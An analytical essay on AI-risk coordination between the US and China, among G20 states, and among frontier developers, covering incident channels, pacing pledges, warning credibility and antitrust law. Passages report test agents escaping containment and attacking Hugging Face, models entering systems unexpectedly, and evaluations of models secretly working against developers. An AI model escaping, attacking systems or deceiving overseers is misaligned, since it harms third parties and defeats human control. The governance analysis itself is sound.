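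Whether a state gains by warning a rival about an incident depends largely on whether the rival would notice it anyway. Suppose an American AI system accidentally attacks a Chinese network, and there is a 5% chance that China takes this for a deliberate attack, leading to a crisis that does 100 units of harm to each side. If a prompt warning cuts that chance to 1%, it reduces the expected harm to each side by 4 units. The warning might also do the United States 2 units of harm by revealing a weakness, but the United States would still gain overall. If the system instead misbehaves inside an American laboratory and China has noticed nothing, a warning would prevent no crisis and would still reveal the weakness. States will therefore tend to use an incident channel to report accidents that the other side can already see, and not the near misses from which both could learn most.

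Shared evaluation methods raise a different difficulty. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, warns that working out how to test for a dangerous capability can come close to working out how to build it. He would still share a technique with an adversary if it made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable.

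In the earlier example of the careful leader and the less careful follower, the total risk of disaster was 22%. If a shared technique cuts the follower's risk of causing a disaster from 40% to 30%, the total falls to 21%. Sharing the technique would lower the total unless it also raised the follower's chance of being first from 10% to at least 20%. A leader that also minds losing its lead would want a larger reduction in risk before sharing.

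Limits on training do worst on all three conditions. The two governments may not fear the same disaster equally, checking a limit requires inspecting data centers or the models themselves, and a country that secretly broke the limit could win the race. Trump also refused to slow American AI after the September summit, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But better monitoring could help with the second and third conditions. For example, the chips that Aarne and Petrie propose could prove how a country had used its computing power while revealing less than a human inspector would see.

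### Why full compliance may mean little

States tend to keep promises that meet these conditions, which can make such agreements look more successful than they are. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states choose which treaties to sign, and that if they mostly sign treaties that ask for little, they will comply whether or not anyone enforces them. Downs and colleagues were replying to scholars who had observed that states keep most of their treaties, usually without any threat of punishment, and had concluded that enforcement matters little.

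In their view, the important feature of an agreement is its depth, or how far it makes members depart from what they would have done anyway. Deeper agreements can bring larger gains, but they also increase the temptation to cheat. The six-actor example from the theory of coalitions shows both effects. Each actor makes an effort of 1 on its own, and the best joint plan is for everyone to make an effort of 6. An actor cheats by secretly going back to 1 while the others stay at 6.

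| Effort that all six promise | Gain to each from the agreement | Extra gain from cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | 10.5 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 12.5 | 12.5 |

If the group can impose a penalty of at most 2, it cannot enforce an effort above 3. Six sensible actors would then promise 3 and all would comply, but they would give up more than a third of the possible gain. With no penalty, they would promise 1 and all would still comply.

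A few violations don't make an agreement a failure. If all six promised 4 and one cheated while the others kept their promise, their total would be 85.5, compared with 81 if all six promised 3 and complied.

By this measure the promise about nuclear launch is shallow, since neither government is known to have planned to give the decision to a machine. It could become deeper with no change to its wording. If faster weapons left leaders only a minute or two to respond, the pressure to automate the decision would grow, and the promise would begin to rule out something a government wanted to do.

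### More members or more demanding terms

Demanding terms also discourage states from joining. Suppose state A would accept up to 6 units of extra restraint, B up to 4 and C only 1. A common rule of 4 units each would attract A and B, for a total of 8. Including C would mean lowering the rule to 1 unit each, for a total of only 3. This is the usual argument for starting with a small and committed group.

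In *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004), Michael Gilligan replied that the trade-off between broad membership and deep commitments comes from holding every member to the same rule. If members may take on different obligations, A can promise 6, B 4 and C 1, for a total of 11, and admitting C no longer weakens what A and B do.

His reply works better for clean air than for a race. A state that cuts its pollution deeply is no worse off when a neighbor joins with a weaker obligation. But A may refuse to give up 6 units of AI development while C gives up 1, because the difference could let C overtake it. Still, rivals have sometimes accepted unequal limits. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan could keep about three tons of battleships for every five that Britain or the United States kept. The arrangement lasted until Japan gave notice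 in 1934 that it would leave.

Rival states may accept different kinds of obligations more readily than unequal amounts of the same restraint. A state with large data centers could open some of them to inspection, while one with strong research institutes could supply the tests. Neither state would have to slow down more than the other.

### What researchers think rivals could work on

In 2025, two research teams looked for topics on which the United States and China might cooperate. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 documents from the two countries, including laws, government standards, company white papers and the papers that companies publish with new models. Researchers fluent in English and Chinese read the documents line by line and labeled each relevant passage by the risk it concerned and the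 approach to governing AI it favored, using labels adapted from AGORA, a Georgetown University archive of AI rules. Two of the researchers then separately judged whether the countries' positions on each topic overlapped strongly, moderately or weakly, and settled disagreements by discussion.

One study found at least moderate overlap between rival states on every major category of risk except privacy. They shared concerns about opaque algorithms and unreliable systems, and agreed on the value of consulting many groups and on using AI to improve safety.

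Some of this evidence is out of date. The team collected the documents in April 2024, and President Biden's executive order on AI, which supplied many of the American passages, is no longer in force. The sample included about twice as many Chinese documents as American ones, but roughly equal numbers of passages from each country. The team relied on discussion instead of formally measuring how consistently different researchers applied the labels.

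Two states with similar concerns don't necessarily have a reason to cooperate. The US and Chinese governments may both want companies to tell users how an AI system works, but Americans lose nothing when Chinese users aren't told, so each government can deal with the problem alone. Shared concerns are useful for starting a dialogue, since officials could discuss them without quarrelling, but the subjects they agree on most may not be the ones where either side needs the other.

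*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), by Ben Bucknall and co-authors, considers whether joint research would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival an opportunity to do harm. It finds that ways of verifying what an AI developer has done and shared protocols are suitable areas for cooperation.

Verification is an interesting choice for cooperation because limits on AI training fail largely for lack of a way to check compliance. Two governments that reject any limit today could still have their scientists work on how to check one, without committing to anything. If the work succeeded, a limit would be easier to agree on later.

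### The record between Washington and Beijing

In 2024, American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva. That November, Biden and Xi affirmed at a meeting in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they set up no way to check that either country complied.

After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI, the South China Morning Post (2026) reported. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned talks as the first on AI under the Trump administration. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bessent met Chinese officials just before Xi came to Washington in September, and that the American side proposed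 an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

Both governments published the results of the summit. The American wording below comes from The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and the Chinese wording comes from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

| | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
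| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The American and Chinese texts are so similar that officials probably negotiated them together, though they left the name of the technology largely unsettled. The White House announced that both countries had agreed to call it "super intelligence". According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, Beijing replied that it respected the American wording but kept its own term.

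The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. But an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), found no major breakthrough in the summit overall. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, insisted the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

#### What an incident is, and who would answer

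The White House did not say what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it is also unclear what each side would tell the other. In their September texts, the two governments set no threshold of damage, no deadline for sending a warning and no rules for staffing the line, including which agency on each side would answer it.

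These gaps made the channel easier to announce, but they also make it harder to use, because officials in Washington and Beijing could reasonably disagree about which incidents call for a warning. For example, a model might escape from its developer's network and do no damage abroad, or criminals in a third country might attack a bank with a Chinese model. Until the two governments settle such cases, silence on the line could mean that nothing has happened or that the other side has decided an incident doesn't call for a warning.

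Even the November exchange was ambiguous, since The Korea Times took it to mean the leaders' meeting that month, while ABC News described a dialogue devoted to AI.

#### The Shenzhen meeting

On 16 November, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese customers' remote access to advanced chips, and China objected. Trump arrived in Shenzhen two days later for the summit of Asia-Pacific economies and met Xi on 19 November. Xi called on the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). In the Chinese account, both sides promised more cooperation on AI and an action plan for the whole relationship. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* again reported no major breakthrough.

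Bessent described the most specific result to CNBC on 20 November, but he gave two versions of it. In one, the presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The first would cover a drone that chooses its own target, but the second might not. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance. The governments also still have to decide which actions are major.

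A broad version of this promise would require much more than the one about nuclear launch and would be harder to keep. Drones that act without waiting for an operator can react faster and keep fighting when the enemy jams their radio links. A side that secretly used them could gain a real advantage, and the other side would struggle to prove the violation. A narrow version would require little, because few governments would let a machine start a major operation. Bessent's assurance that competition would not affect the agreement is much more believable for the narrow version.

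The United States and China may be taking easy issues first. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, suggested in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that they might start with something like farm trade, which is simpler than AI or chip controls, to show results and build trust. That trust could help with AI if distrust is the main obstacle, but a soybean deal doesn't change the value of being first in AI.

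### Three views of the next step

An agreement with binding limits would do the most for safety if it held, and it need not cover all training. Siddiqui and colleagues describe the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of unofficial meetings where scientists from both countries drew up red lines against, among other things, AI systems that copy themselves without permission or deceive regulators. Few governments would want such systems, so a red line meets the first condition better than a general cap does. But someone still has to test a country's most advanced models for violations, which brings back the problem of what the tests reveal.

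Crisis management has the smaller aim of stopping an accident from turning into a confrontation. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, told the Associated Press that the September summit's emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms suggested an effort to make stability last. The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent during the Cold War by cooperating to prevent accidental nuclear detonations. But a hotline comes into use after something has gone wrong. It does not make AI systems safer, and a call between two governments will not stop a system that neither controls.

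Sheehan's proposal, "AI safety in parallel", lies between the two. He thinks binding agreements are probably impossible for now, and that the United States and China should each reduce the risks from their own AI because their own security requires it, whatever the other does. Talks would help each country judge how seriously the other takes the danger and learn from the other's experience. For instance, the United States has more experience testing for dangerous capabilities, and China has more experience running a national model registration system.

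This second purpose doesn't require trust. American officials could not just take China's word that it was testing for some risk, but Sheehan argues that a long technical conversation often makes it obvious whether the other side has thought hard about the problem. That would help in a stag hunt, where each side prefers to cooperate if the other will, but it would not be enough in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by defecting whatever the other does.

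Sheehan also wants to keep bargaining out of the talks. If Chinese officials offered to do more on safety in return for looser chip controls, he would walk away, because he thinks a government that acts only as a concession will do the work half-heartedly. In the models of unequal rivals, by contrast, a laggard may need something in return before it will hold back at all. A grudging partner can cheat on safety research by doing it badly, since the quality of research is hard to judge from outside. It can't so easily cheat on a promise to leave chips switched off if the other side can monitor them. Bargaining therefore suits verifiable limits better than it suits the safety work Sheehan has in mind.

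He treats a binding agreement as a possible bonus and concedes that his approach may not be enough. His approach is the most practical of the three now because neither government has to give up anything it values. For the same reason, it cannot be expected to slow either government when safety and speed conflict.

### Summit declarations and the proposed G20 compact

Larger groups of states have mostly produced declarations of principle. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, which acknowledged that misuse or loss of control of AI could be catastrophic but did not require signatories to limit AI. At the Seoul summit in 2024, China did not sign the governments' joint statement, although the Chinese developer Zhipu AI joined the companies' pledges. The same year, China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe AI at the United Nations.

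At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, while the United States and Britain refused for nearly opposite reasons. US Vice President JD Vance complained there of "hand-wringing about safety", whereas the British government found the text too vague about global governance and too weak on national security. Governments may therefore stay out of an agreement because it asks for too little or emphasizes the wrong things, as well as because it asks for too much.

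Britain is now attempting something more substantial. In September 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced that he would use Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, to seek a global agreement on AI, with Britain as an honest broker, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. On 30 November he named it the Manchester Compact and set out four "guardrails", which appear in the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026):

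- People can tell when AI is going wrong and can step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public, including in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham was responding partly to a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Although highly uncertain, AISI judged that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to control them.

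Almost any government could accept the first and last guardrails as statements of principle. The middle two would also require developers to disclose failures and let outsiders examine their work. How much the compact constrains developers will depend mainly on how much access the independent experts get, who appoints them, and whether a bad result has consequences.

The timetable is also a problem. AISI is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026, but the leaders' summit in Manchester is not until 27–28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait that long, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

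American opposition may matter more than the delay. Stan reports that the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI. Trump spoke out against global rules for the technology on the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* ("Coalition of the Willing" for AI, 2026), a Greek account of Politico's reporting, describes a plan that has to reconcile American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies.

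Such a coalition could adopt stricter terms than the whole G20 could, but without the United States and China it would leave out the governments with authority over most frontier developers. One way around this is to give states different obligations, as Gilligan suggests. States that host frontier developers could promise to give evaluators access, and the others could contribute money or staff, or agree to report attacks on their own networks. This arrangement would still depend on the United States accepting an outside check.

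Some of the work can begin without waiting for the G20 to agree on a compact. Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries and its independent model evaluations to AI companies.

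## Agreements among AI developers

AI companies can also cooperate without waiting for their governments. The table compares five arrangements that frontier developers have joined since 2023.

| Arrangement | Who joined | What they share or promise | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum (2023) | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Some safety information; money for outside research | No known penalty |
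| Seoul commitments (2024) | 16 companies at first, including China's Zhipu AI | To publish a safety plan and hold back a model that is too risky | Bad publicity |
| EU code of practice (2025) | Most large Western developers; Meta declined and xAI signed one chapter of three | Documentation, respect for copyright, risk assessment | Possible fines under EU law, which also binds companies that did not sign |
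| Joint evaluation (2025) | OpenAI and Anthropic | Each tests the other's released models | The other can stop too |
| White House accord (2026) | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Internal controls and checks, an outside auditor, a board committee | No legal penalty |

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry non-profit that funds independent safety research and runs a voluntary information-sharing scheme for its members. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) notes that very few details of the scheme are public, so outsiders cannot tell how much the members exchange. Only four companies are in both the Forum and the White House accord. Of the two, Microsoft and Amazon are only in the Forum, and xAI and Nvidia are only in the accord.

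In the Seoul commitments, each company promised to state the threshold at which a risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that threshold. But each company sets its own threshold, so it can keep its promise by choosing one it doesn't expect to reach or by raising the threshold when it is about to reach it.

Companies sign the EU code to show how they will meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright. The Act still applies to both companies. A developer could avoid these duties altogether only by giving up sales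 in Europe, which makes free-riding much less attractive than under the Seoul commitments.

The joint evaluation needed no enforcement because each company could stop testing if the other did. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) points out that the two companies tested only models already on the market, and suggests that they may have feared attention from regulators if they went further. Each may also have been unwilling to show a competitor its next product.

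The White House accord became more definite on 3 December 2026, when officials and the six signatories agreed on dates for carrying it out. CNA lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls.
- By the same day, each "will aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

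The auditors are due a month before the standards they would check, and the board meeting is only an aim. The controls are partly meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all reported such incidents before signing, according to Mascellino, so each already had a strong reason to want the controls. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. These meetings could matter more than the first set of dates, because companies that expect to meet again have more to lose by breaking their commitments.

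### Promises that depend on rivals

A company that fears falling behind can promise to hold back only if certain conditions are met, as OpenAI does in its charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI promises to stop competing with the project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Felstead observes that the charter does not define what makes a project safety-conscious or how close to AGI it must be.

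If every developer promised to stop its own project and help a rival that was ahead and careful enough, each would have to judge whether a rival met those conditions. A developer that thought itself both the most careful and the closest to success would never have to stop. If two developers each thought the other was ahead, both would stop, and neither would have a project left for the other to help. The promise could work across the industry only if someone other than the developers decided which project was ahead and safe enough.

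Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company should have as its models become more dangerous, used to include a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

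The new condition makes sense because a pause can raise the total risk if it lets a less careful rival get ahead. But it allows the least restraint in a close race, when the temptation to neglect safety is greatest. Suppose every developer would pause only while it was at least three months ahead. If the leader is two months ahead, nobody pauses, however dangerous the models are. If it is five months ahead and the others continue at their usual speed, it pauses for two months and then starts again.

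In June 2026 Anthropic made a different conditional promise, saying it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). This condition can be met in a close race, but each developer may wait for another to go first.

In a group of five developers, one might be willing to pause whatever the others do, while the other four would pause only after one, two, three and four others had, respectively. All five would then pause, one after another. If the first developer instead waited for one other to pause, and nothing else changed, none of them would pause. The sociologist Mark Granovetter used a similar example in 1978 to show that two crowds whose members want almost the same things can behave completely differently.

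In 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked all laboratories to pause large training runs for six months, and none did. Felstead thinks this was plainly because no laboratory could be confident that the others would also pause.

Developers could avoid this problem by promising to pause on the same day, provided that all of them had signed and an evaluator confirmed that all had stopped. Under this minimum-participation clause, one holdout could still block the pause. The developers would also have to agree in advance on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic lists these as requirements for a credible pause.

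### Pacing in the autumn of 2026

By the summer of 2026, some heads of AI companies were openly discussing a slowdown. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in July that he had talked to the White House about the need to pace development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). That month, agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its frontier training and moved resources to safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. These steps were a response to its own failure and were not part of an agreement.

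On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for the whole industry to slow down. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and he feared that within six to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives a team of outside experts ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
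2. **Democratic coordination.** Developers in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to embedded evaluators whatever its competitors did. Banks offer a precedent, since their regulators sometimes place supervisors inside them.

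#### Who endorsed the plan and who acted on it

Within nine hours, leading figures at three competitors had endorsed the essay. Berkowitz (2026) quotes their responses in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) posted "Dario is right". Altman agreed on the need to "pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed working through.

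ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman also promised to match the commitment to embed evaluators, and said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. The posts by Musk and Hassabis did not commit their companies to anything. None of the three accepted a specific limit on the speed of progress, which would have been a much bigger concession than letting evaluators in.

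David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that a refusal would show that their appeal was a bid for regulatory capture. A company that slows down to its own disadvantage gives better evidence of sincerity than one that writes an essay. But a refusal would prove less than Sacks thinks, because a developer in a stag hunt may sincerely want a joint slowdown and still have good reason not to slow down alone.

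On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations that study or test AI models: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The evaluators have less access than the term "employee-like" suggests. Zvi Mowshowitz describes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A team of six will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers, and whether the company's safeguards would detect it. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings just because they are unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

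Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but thinks the terms fall short of Altman's promise. Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz judges that the laboratories in general have not given the full access they promised, because even a company with good intentions has intellectual property to protect. Developers' need for secrecy has therefore limited even the least demanding of the three steps.

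#### OpenAI's proposal for a limit

Altman had explained to his staff three pacing proposals under discussion in the industry, according to The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*. On 30 November, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

*OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) describes a proposal that would require a developer to show it had sufficient safeguards before building a more powerful system. The limit on how powerful systems could be might rise as safeguards improved and people themselves became more capable. The first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does. OpenAI suggests comparing models using perplexity alongside other tests.

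Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. If p is the probability that the model gave to a piece that actually came next, perplexity is

exp(−average of ln p).

A model that always gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. If it gives a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2, so lower perplexity means better prediction. Perplexity takes little compute to measure and doesn't require anyone to judge the model's answers. But results depend on the text and on how each model divides it into pieces, so developers would need a common method and a text that no model had seen in training. Perplexity also doesn't measure what a model can do with tools or more time to reason, so other tests would still be necessary.

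OpenAI called on other leading developers to make the same commitment. In September it had stopped training and testing its strongest models while it worked on safety and security. According to A News, it cited the resulting competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards.

#### Amodei's principles and Anthropic's delay

Amodei published his second essay on the same day, and addressed it mainly to lawmakers. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report, describes five principles for a law covering companies at or near the frontier:

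- **Risk assessment.** Companies assess risks when they start to train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as when they release it. They also disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** A public agency or an approved outsider tests the models, and the authorities can block a model that poses an unacceptable risk.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Independent experts get access close to an employee's.
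- **A waiting period.** A company waits about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. The regulator can extend the wait.
- **Standards that rise with capability.** The authorities can stop the training or deployment of a model whose safeguards do not match what it can do.

The waiting period is meant to keep AI from designing its own successors without human involvement. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause, even if they obeyed every rule. A law of this kind would bind developers that never endorsed his essay, but it would have to get past a White House that has dismissed calls for regulation, as Stanton (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

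Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January 2027, and said that it would wait longer if security and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend) had not improved enough by then. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes Amodei as saying that no safety incident had prompted the delay. Small-scale research continues. Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, with more than 100 others to follow.

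Anthropic is testing its own waiting period of only 14 days. During that time, if it has found a new model safe to use internally, it may use the model for safety and security research but not for research on making the next generation more capable. The wait is less than a quarter of the shorter period that Amodei wants the law to require. This difference is roughly what one would expect from a company that will accept a long delay only if its competitors do too.

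The delays at OpenAI and Anthropic came at different times and for different reasons. Neither company had promised the other that it would wait, so each could use the other's delay to catch up.

### Why a rival doubts a warning

A joint slowdown would be easier to arrange if one developer could convince the others that it had found a danger. But the others have reason to suspect it of exaggerating, because a developer gains if its competitors slow down. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) examines this problem for two laboratories that each have a private warning system. Each laboratory decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

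To illustrate the effect of suspicion, suppose there is a 20% chance that the next generation of models is dangerous. Laboratory A has a test that raises an alarm 90% of the time if the models are dangerous and 10% if they are safe. Laboratory B will slow down only if it thinks danger is more likely than not.

If A always reports honestly, a warning raises B's estimate of the danger from 20% to 69%, and B slows down. If B believes that A would invent a warning half of the time when its test had found nothing, the same warning raises B's estimate only to 30%, and B does not slow down, even if the warning is genuine.

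A can escape the problem by letting B check its warnings. If B could catch 80% of invented warnings, a warning that passed the check would raise B's estimate to 54%, enough for B to slow down. A would also have less reason to invent warnings. This fits the model's finding that a warning can be as credible as possible only if the rival is close to verifying the evidence for itself.

#### Selective disclosure

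A developer can also mislead by sharing only some of its real results. Suppose A runs five such tests and shows B only one that raised an alarm. Even if the models are safe, there is a 41% chance that at least one of five independent tests will raise a false alarm. If B knows that A selects results this way, it will raise its estimate that the models are dangerous only to 38%, instead of the 69% it would reach if A had run a single test and it had raised an alarm. If A had shown all five results and only one was an alarm, B would rightly conclude that the models were probably safe, because dangerous ones would have set off most of the tests.

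In the model, laboratories can undermine trust in what they share by choosing evidence that makes a warning look more severe. The damage can last because the laboratory that receives the warning will discount the sender's next one too. Developers could limit this damage by agreeing in advance which tests to run and sharing every result, including the reassuring ones.

#### When both believe the warning

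The model's other main result is a "hysteresis trap", in which even compelling warnings do not produce joint action because laboratories, afraid of losing their position in the race, demand too much evidence before acting. Hysteresis means that a system's state depends on its past as well as on present conditions.

Suppose a safety project would prevent a loss of 10 to the laboratory that carries it out. The laboratory gives up 6 if its rival keeps racing, but only 2 if the rival also has a project, because then neither loses ground to the other. It will start alone only if the risk of that loss is above 60%, but once both have started, each will continue if the risk is above 20%. A credible warning that puts the risk at 40% is therefore enough to keep both projects going, but not enough to start them unless the laboratories have some way to start together.

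### What antitrust law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, such as price-fixing, as illegal "per se", without considering the justification. Agreements to limit output usually fall into this category, and a joint pause might count as one because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

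Sharing information about technical threats is much safer. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced that properly designed exchanges about cyberattacks were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* sees this as a useful model for AI, but warns that it doesn't necessarily settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. Together with Felstead's analysis of different kinds of pause, it suggests roughly this ranking:

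| What developers do | Antitrust risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Share security flaws, signs of attack and defenses | Low | The information is technical and says nothing about prices or plans |
| Pause separately, each by its own decision | Low | There is no agreement |
| Test each other's unreleased models | Uncertain | The tests may reveal product plans |
| Hire the same auditor, whose findings trigger pauses | Substantial, but easier to defend | One company's failed test can still halt another's work |
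| Promise each other to pause | High | A court could treat it as a plain limit on output |

For a pause to work, developers need firm commitments, a duty to notify each other, verification and some consequence for cheating. These features also make a pause legally dangerous, because all of them would help a prosecutor prove that an agreement existed.

Companies could argue that a pause protects the public, but the Supreme Court has rejected a similar defense. A society of engineers had banned competitive bidding among its members, arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe work. The Court held that the law does not allow competitors to decide that competition itself is harmful. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic when the danger is catastrophic and falls mostly on outsiders. But to find out, a company would have to risk years of litigation, triple damages, and suits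 by state attorneys general, who need not follow federal policy. Those risks may deter it even if it would eventually win.

#### Proposals for reform

Felstead proposes several ways to reduce the uncertainty. Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which already protects joint research by applying the rule of reason and limiting damages to actual losses. The act excludes agreements that restrict output, so he would add a narrow exception for output limits demonstrably linked to a risk, under a public, time-limited and reviewable process. Congress could also protect the sharing of information about AI dangers, as it did for cyber threats in 2015.

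Felstead considers a law that requires developers to stop at specified thresholds the cleanest solution, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy, but also the least likely in the near term. The Justice Department and the FTC could act sooner by updating the guidelines on collaboration between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024. The Justice Department could also review a particular plan if the companies submitted it.

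#### The fear of protecting incumbents

By early October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson called the request "moat-digging," meaning that the companies were trying to keep competitors out. Hanley and Rao call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026).

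The objection has merit because a slowdown can be profitable even if the danger is small. Each new model makes the previous ones less valuable, so companies that agree to release models less often can earn more from those they already have. They might also spend less on chips and staff. If they wrote the safety standards together, they could choose ones too expensive for a smaller competitor to meet. To outsiders, such a slowdown would look much like one needed for safety.

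Some former officials, including Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, think no antitrust exemption is needed. Kanter argues that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate work on safety and security. He is probably right about exchanging technical information, but his argument doesn't settle whether a joint pause would be legal. A narrow exception would meet both concerns better than a general exemption, especially if an independent evaluator had to find the danger first and the permission expired after a few months.

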